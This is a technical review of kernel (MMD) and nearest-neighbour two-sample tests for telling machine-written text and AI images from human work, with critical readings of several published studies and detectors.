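The values are rejection rates at a significance level of 0.05. The Gaussian kernel did better than the classifier on the particle data, which have only four dimensions, and worse on images. The deep kernel did best on all three datasets.

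### Counting nearest neighbours

*ASK-NN*, from July 2026, describes a test that needs neither a bandwidth nor training. One sample serves as the reference. In the simplest version, the test finds the nearest neighbour of each reference text among all the other texts and counts how many of these neighbours also belong to the reference sample. If 1,000 human and 1,000 model texts come from the same distribution, the expected count is 1,000 × 999/1,999, or about 500. A much higher count means that reference texts tend to lie closest to one another, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

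The experiments compared the nearest-neighbour test with the MMD on artificial data with 250 observations per sample and up to 2,500 dimensions. The MMD did better when the two distributions had different centres. When they had the same centre but the second distribution was more spread out than the reference, the nearest-neighbour test did better and the MMD came second.

An older nearest-neighbour test, which counts matches in both samples, lost almost all its power against differences in spread. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour of nearly every point comes from the narrower distribution, so the narrower sample has too many matches, the wider one has too few, and the excess and shortfall cancel in the total. Counting matches only in the reference sample avoids this, but if the human texts are the reference and the model's texts are less varied, the count falls below 500 and the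 test doesn't reject. A team that suspects its model of being repetitive should therefore use the model's texts as the reference, and decide this before seeing the data.

On real text, the test compared human-written scientific abstracts with abstracts by GPT-4. It detected the difference reliably at moderate sample sizes, as did most of the other tests. But its normal approximation didn't keep false rejections at the intended rate, and label shuffling was needed to correct this. Its main practical advantage over the MMD is that it takes less time and memory for large samples.

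*ASK-NN* also tried the statistic as a detector of hallucinations, answers that the supplied documents don't support. The detector compares a language model's hidden states for the prompt with those for the response. Its score is the probability that it rates a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a sound one. The nearest-neighbour test scored higher than the MMD in five of six comparisons, but usually by 0.03 or less, about the size of the reported uncertainty. The one large gain was from 0.68 to 0.78.

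### Why closeness to human text is not quality

All of these methods measure similarity to a reference, and a collection can differ from the reference even if every text in it is good. *Open CDLM* selected a quarter of a pool of human-written texts because their embeddings resembled that of one text. This selection had a MAUVE score of 0.43 when the embedding averaged over tokens, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary sample of human text. It scored 0.96 when the embedding came from the last token alone.

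The distance can also stay almost the same when the texts get worse. When *Open CDLM* replaced 13 tokens in the middle of every 128-token text with words from another text, MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.958, although a reader would notice the interruption immediately and perplexity rose from 26 to 44.

MAUVE's high correlation with human ratings is consistent with this. The ratings compared GPT-2 models, whose texts often wandered or repeated themselves, so output that was more like human writing was also better. For a model that already writes fluently, more humanlike text may not be better, since a perfect imitation of the customers' reviews would include reviews of the wrong product. The shop has to ask readers whether the reviews are good.

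## What published tests of machine text have found

In their study of intellectual property law, Mukherjee and Chang ran the whole procedure on human-written patent abstracts, comparing abstracts from different technical fields. Their comparison of human and AI work used images, so none of their experiments included machine-written text.

### A complete test on patent abstracts

Mukherjee and Chang drew 1,000 patent abstracts from each of three sections of the International Patent Classification: human necessities (such as food and farming), chemistry, and electricity. They deleted header lines that named the section. The embedding model GIST-small-Embedding-v0 turned each abstract into 384 numbers, and UMAP reduced these to 64. Each test compared two sets of 500 abstracts, using a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set to the median distance in that comparison, 500 shuffles, and a significance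 level of 0.01.

| Sections compared | Squared MMD | Abstracts per side for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and electricity | 0.72 | 7 |
| Human necessities and electricity | 0.45 | 8 to 15 |
| Human necessities and chemistry | 0.37 | 15 |

All three comparisons rejected equality. None of the three control tests, which each compared two halves of 500 from the same section, rejected it. Three controls can reveal a serious mistake in the procedure, but they are too few to check a false-rejection rate of 1%. The evidence for that rate is the proof that permutation tests are exact.

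The proof assumes that the team chose the embedding before seeing the test data. Mukherjee and Chang preferred GIST to another embedding model because it gave a clearer signal in their MMD framework. If they compared the two models on these same abstracts, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, although differences this large would almost certainly also appear in a test on new abstracts.

The paper's appendix explains that UMAP needs more items than the number of dimensions it produces, so the 14 abstracts in the tests with seven per side are too few for 64 dimensions. Either these tests skipped UMAP, or they used a version fitted to many more abstracts. In the second case, a court with only seven documents per side would need a larger collection to run the same test.

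### Why so few samples were enough

The smallest p-value the test can produce explains part of this finding. At these settings, it prevents the test from reaching 95% power with fewer than six items per side. The digit comparisons needed about that many, and comparing chemistry with electricity took only one more. The limit doesn't explain why comparing human necessities with chemistry, which overlap more, took 15 abstracts.

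In one digit experiment with five images per digit, a test with a linear kernel rejected in 86 of 100 trials, although ties should limit the rejection rate to about 64%. Rounding is a likely cause. A shuffle that exchanges the two groups has the same MMD as the real labels, but adding the numbers in a different order may give a slightly smaller value that the program doesn't count as a tie. The program should therefore treat values within a tiny tolerance as equal.

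The main explanation is that the groups are far apart. If two groups form tight clusters that don't overlap, slightly more than half of all pairs have one member in each cluster, so the median distance is about the gap between the clusters. The similarity across the gap is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, and the squared MMD is about 2 × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.79. Chemistry and electricity, at 0.72, are close to this value for complete separation. The digit embeddings came from a network that already classified digits with 99.1% accuracy.

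Groups that are closer together take far more data to tell apart. Among human paintings, Impressionism and Realism had a squared MMD of 0.027. If the centred similarities have a root-mean-square value of 0.2, the null standard deviation is about 0.57/n with n paintings per side, so it takes about 85 paintings per side for this difference to reach four null standard deviations. A model's reviews could easily be closer than that to customers' reviews of the same products. In the running example, reliably detecting a squared MMD of 0.001 takes about 1,000 reviews per side.

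### The comparison of human and AI art

For the art comparison, Mukherjee and Chang used paintings in ten styles and images generated by Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, with 250 images per style from each source. They embedded the images with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and again used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to 64 dimensions. The test detected a difference between human and AI images in all ten styles, and it detected no difference in any of the 30 controls.

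To interpret the distances, Mukherjee and Chang measured the squared MMD between human art movements. It ranged from 0.027 for Impressionism and Realism to 0.859 for Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e, a tradition of Japanese prints. The squared MMD between human art and Stable Diffusion's images averaged 0.837, which they describe as comparable to that between Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e.

A scale based on human groups is a good idea, but this one doesn't measure distance well near the top. Each comparison sets its own bandwidth, so two tight, separate clusters score about 0.79 whether the gap between them is narrow or wide. Values of 0.837 and 0.859 therefore show that both pairs barely overlap, not that they are equally far apart. UMAP can also widen a narrow gap. Later in the paper, the average for human art and Stable Diffusion with CLIP is only 0.235. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the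 later analysis may have used the original vectors.

Mukherjee and Chang also claim that noise and watermarks don't cause false rejections. They tested this by comparing 200 clean images of a digit with altered copies of the same images, and nearly every p-value was 1.00. Independent samples from one source would give p-values spread between 0 and 1. These are so high because each altered image is paired with its original, and ordinary shuffling ignores the pairing. The reported squared MMD of about −0.004 is also what the unbiased estimator gives for two identical sets of 200 images with an average similarity of 0.6. The results suggest that the alterations hardly change the embeddings, but a test that ignores the pairing would probably miss a moderate effect too. With paintings, the test did reject once the noise was strong enough.

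### Does a rejection rule out copying?

Mukherjee and Chang argue from the art results that the generator mostly creates new combinations. If it merely reproduced its training data, they reason, its output would have the same distribution as human art, but the test rejects equality. Their earlier paper, *Charting the Parrot's Song*, tested digits and art but no text. It presents similar results as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, the view that such models stitch together patterns from their training data.

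The test does not show whether a machine copies human text. If a machine stored every customer review and reproduced only the favorable ones word for word, the test would reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal, because the complaints are missing, even though every output is a copy. A writer who produced new reviews with the same distribution as the customers' would pass.

| Source | Copies its texts? | Same distribution as the customers? |
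|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored reviews at random | Yes | Very nearly |
| Repeats only favorable reviews | Yes | No |
| Writes new reviews with the customers' habits | No | Yes |
| Writes new reviews with different habits | No | No |

Mukherjee and Chang add that people can hardly tell the AI images from human art. This rules out a source of random noise, but not the selective copier, whose output is human work. It also doesn't count against the view that models recombine their training data, since recombined pieces can have a different distribution from the originals. Mukherjee and Chang's own explanation, that the models recombine learned patterns, is close to that view.

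The size of the MMD puts an upper limit on the share of outputs that are random copies from the training data. If that share is ε, the mixture formula gives a squared MMD of (1 − ε)² times the value for the new outputs alone. The value for the new outputs is at most 2, so a squared MMD of 0.837 implies that ε is at most about 35%, and the later figure of 0.235 implies that it is at most about 66%. A rejection by itself gives a much weaker limit. If 90% of all outputs were copies and the new outputs had a squared MMD of 0.8, the overall value would be 0.008, which a test with 500 images per side could still detect.

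The MMD can miss occasional copies, so Mukherjee and Chang also searched for them. For each of 2,500 images per generator, they found the most similar human painting by three measures. They flagged an image if it was more similar to a painting than 99% of human paintings were to their own nearest neighbours. They flagged none of Stable Diffusion's images and seven of Latent Diffusion's, and none of the seven turned out to be a copy. This search is better evidence about copying than the MMD, but it covered only 2,500 paintings and not the generators' training data.

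They also found that newer generators are further from human art. Across all styles, the squared MMD rose from 0.078 for Latent Diffusion (2021) to 0.169 for FLUX-Krea (2025), which they interpret as growing distinctiveness. But they also note that some newer models often produce photorealistic images when asked for paintings. A generator that misses the requested style moves away from the reference without becoming more creative. They also compared 200 of Monet's water lily paintings with 200 images from each generator, all made from a single prompt, so part of that distance may come from the lack of variety in the prompts.

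### Training a kernel on several models' text

Other researchers use the MMD to detect machine writing in small batches of text, such as the sentences of one paragraph. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained deep kernels to do this in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. They found that the usual training objective works poorly when the machine texts come from several models.

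The kernel network is usually trained to maximize the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation. The squared MMD includes the average similarity between machine texts, so training makes the network treat all machine texts as similar. If half come from ChatGPT and half from an older model with a different style, training reduces the network's sensitivity to the features that distinguish them. The same network processes the human texts, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this can make some of them look less similar to the rest. In their experiments, adding machine sources raised the MMD but also sharply raised its variance, which made the test's power unstable.

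Their solution, MMD-MP, leaves the similarity between machine texts out of the training objective. It maximizes

E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y),

divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, where x and x′ are human texts and y is a machine text. The network then has to keep human texts together and machine texts away from them, but the machine texts can remain scattered. After training, the test goes back to the full MMD, which is zero when the distributions match. The training objective would be negative in that case.

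The table gives the power, in percent, on answers from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. Each kernel learned from 1,000 paragraphs.

| Source of the machine texts | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel, usual objective | MMD-MP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27 | 91 | 92 |
| ChatGPT and a small GPT-Neo | 27 | 74 | 85 |
| ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | 20 | 62 | 80 |

The new objective made little difference with one source of machine text but added 18 percentage points with three. More training data reduced the benefit, which fell from 11 points to 3 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-Neo with 3,100 training paragraphs.

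MMD-MP also helped detect text from models absent from the training data. After training on ChatGPT and GPT-2, its power against GPT-J was 60%, compared with 32% for the usual objective. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a team that trains a kernel on several models' output could still face the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their kernel to single sentences. For one sentence y, the squared MMD from a human sample is a constant minus twice the average similarity of y to the human texts, because k(y, y) is always 1 for this kernel. The score therefore measures only how typical y is of the human sample and can't detect a lack of variety across machine texts. On ChatGPT's sentences, MMD-MP did no better than an ordinary classifier built on the same network. Both had a 96% chance of ranking a machine sentence as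 more likely to be machine-written than a human one.

### When unusual human writing looks machine-made

A two-sample detector compares an unknown text with a collection of human texts and labels it "machine" if the test finds a significant difference. But human writing of a kind not in the collection can also differ from it. The sentences in one text also share a topic and an author, so they are not independent draws from human writing in general.

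Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, replaced this test with a relative one adapted from Bounliphone and colleagues. They used the unknown text as the reference and tested whether it is closer to a collection of human texts or one of machine texts. The null hypothesis is that the unknown text is at least as close to the human texts. If the test doesn't reject this hypothesis, the detector labels the text "human", which gives the writer the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

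The kernel was trained on HC3 with the MMD-MP objective, then tested on other HC3 answers and on answers from TruthfulQA, a different dataset. The table gives the share of human texts that each method wrongly labeled "machine".

| Method | New HC3 answers | TruthfulQA answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, trained kernel | 10% | 88% |
| Relative test, Gaussian kernel | 50% | 100% |
| Relative test, deep kernel without training | 82% | 98% |
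| Relative test, trained kernel | 0% | 0% |

All four methods caught every ChatGPT text in these experiments. The two-sample detector mistakes unfamiliar human writing for machine writing, as its 88% result shows. Song and colleagues credit the relative test with fixing this problem, but the relative test did even worse with a Gaussian kernel, so the improvement required both the relative comparison and the trained kernel. The features also came from a network that OpenAI had trained to detect GPT-2's output, so much of the separation between human and machine text may have existed before the kernel was trained.

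Song and colleagues got the same results with the trained kernel when they raised the significance level from 0.05 to 0.90. The p-values must therefore have been close to 0 for machine texts and close to 1 for human texts, which suggests that the two were easy to tell apart in these datasets. The separation was weaker when GPT-4o rewrote five human essays, but five essays are too few to estimate an error rate.

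Even a perfectly calibrated relative test doesn't limit false accusations to 5%, because its guarantee covers only texts that are at least as close to the human collection as to the machine one. If a person's formal, well-organized essay is closer to ChatGPT's answers, the test is right to reject, but the label "machine" is wrong. Both MMD detectors compute p-values, so *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* isn't quite accurate when it criticizes them for classifying texts without statistical inference. However, those p-values concern distances between distributions, not the probability of accusing a human author.

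### Recent models against human text

Calibrated MMD tests comparing recent models' text with human text still seem to be rare. *Model Equality Testing* uses a calibrated MMD test, but only to compare models with one another. *ASK-NN* includes experiments on human and GPT-4 abstracts, with the MMD as one of several competing tests.

Among studies that mainly compare models with people, the one by Nieth and colleagues comes close to what a team would need. It uses the biased estimate of the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, partly because that kernel has only one bandwidth to set. It then compares each model's distance with the distances between human samples. That comparison is fair only if the samples are the same size, because the bias depends on sample size.

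Developers also use the MMD as a score, as *Open CDLM* does with its Kernel Text Discrepancy. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models prepare training data, embeds each dataset and measures its MMD from a proxy dataset. It fixes the bandwidth so that scores are comparable across datasets, but it uses the biased estimator, which inflates the distance for small datasets. A ranking of datasets should therefore use equal sample sizes or the unbiased estimator.

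Survey researchers have found that machine answers vary less than human answers. They used measures other than MMD, but an MMD test could also detect this difference. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and machine answers to an open question about what drone operators should do with people's data. Requests for deletion appeared in 29.6% of human answers and 11.1% of machine answers. The machine answers covered more themes, with a median of four compared with one, but were more alike. Their average cosine similarity to one another was 0.535, compared with 0.347 among human answers.

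The average similarities among human answers and among machine answers would give the squared MMD with a linear kernel if combined with the average similarity between the two groups. The machine answers may be similar to one another partly because they were longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12 for the human answers.

For multiple-choice answers, researchers can directly compare the percentages choosing each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the real distribution was 0.011 to 0.023 when the prompt asked a model to estimate how a group's answers were distributed, and 0.056 to 0.090 when the model answered as one respondent at a time. A model can therefore estimate the distribution of human answers more accurately than it reproduces that distribution by simulating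 individual respondents, as a pollster might have it do.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat a 2010 experiment on how Koreans choose instant noodles. The data were never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The baseline was the distribution of human purchases pooled across the experimental conditions. Some models matched the human averages well, but none came closer than this baseline to the real distribution of how many packs people bought.
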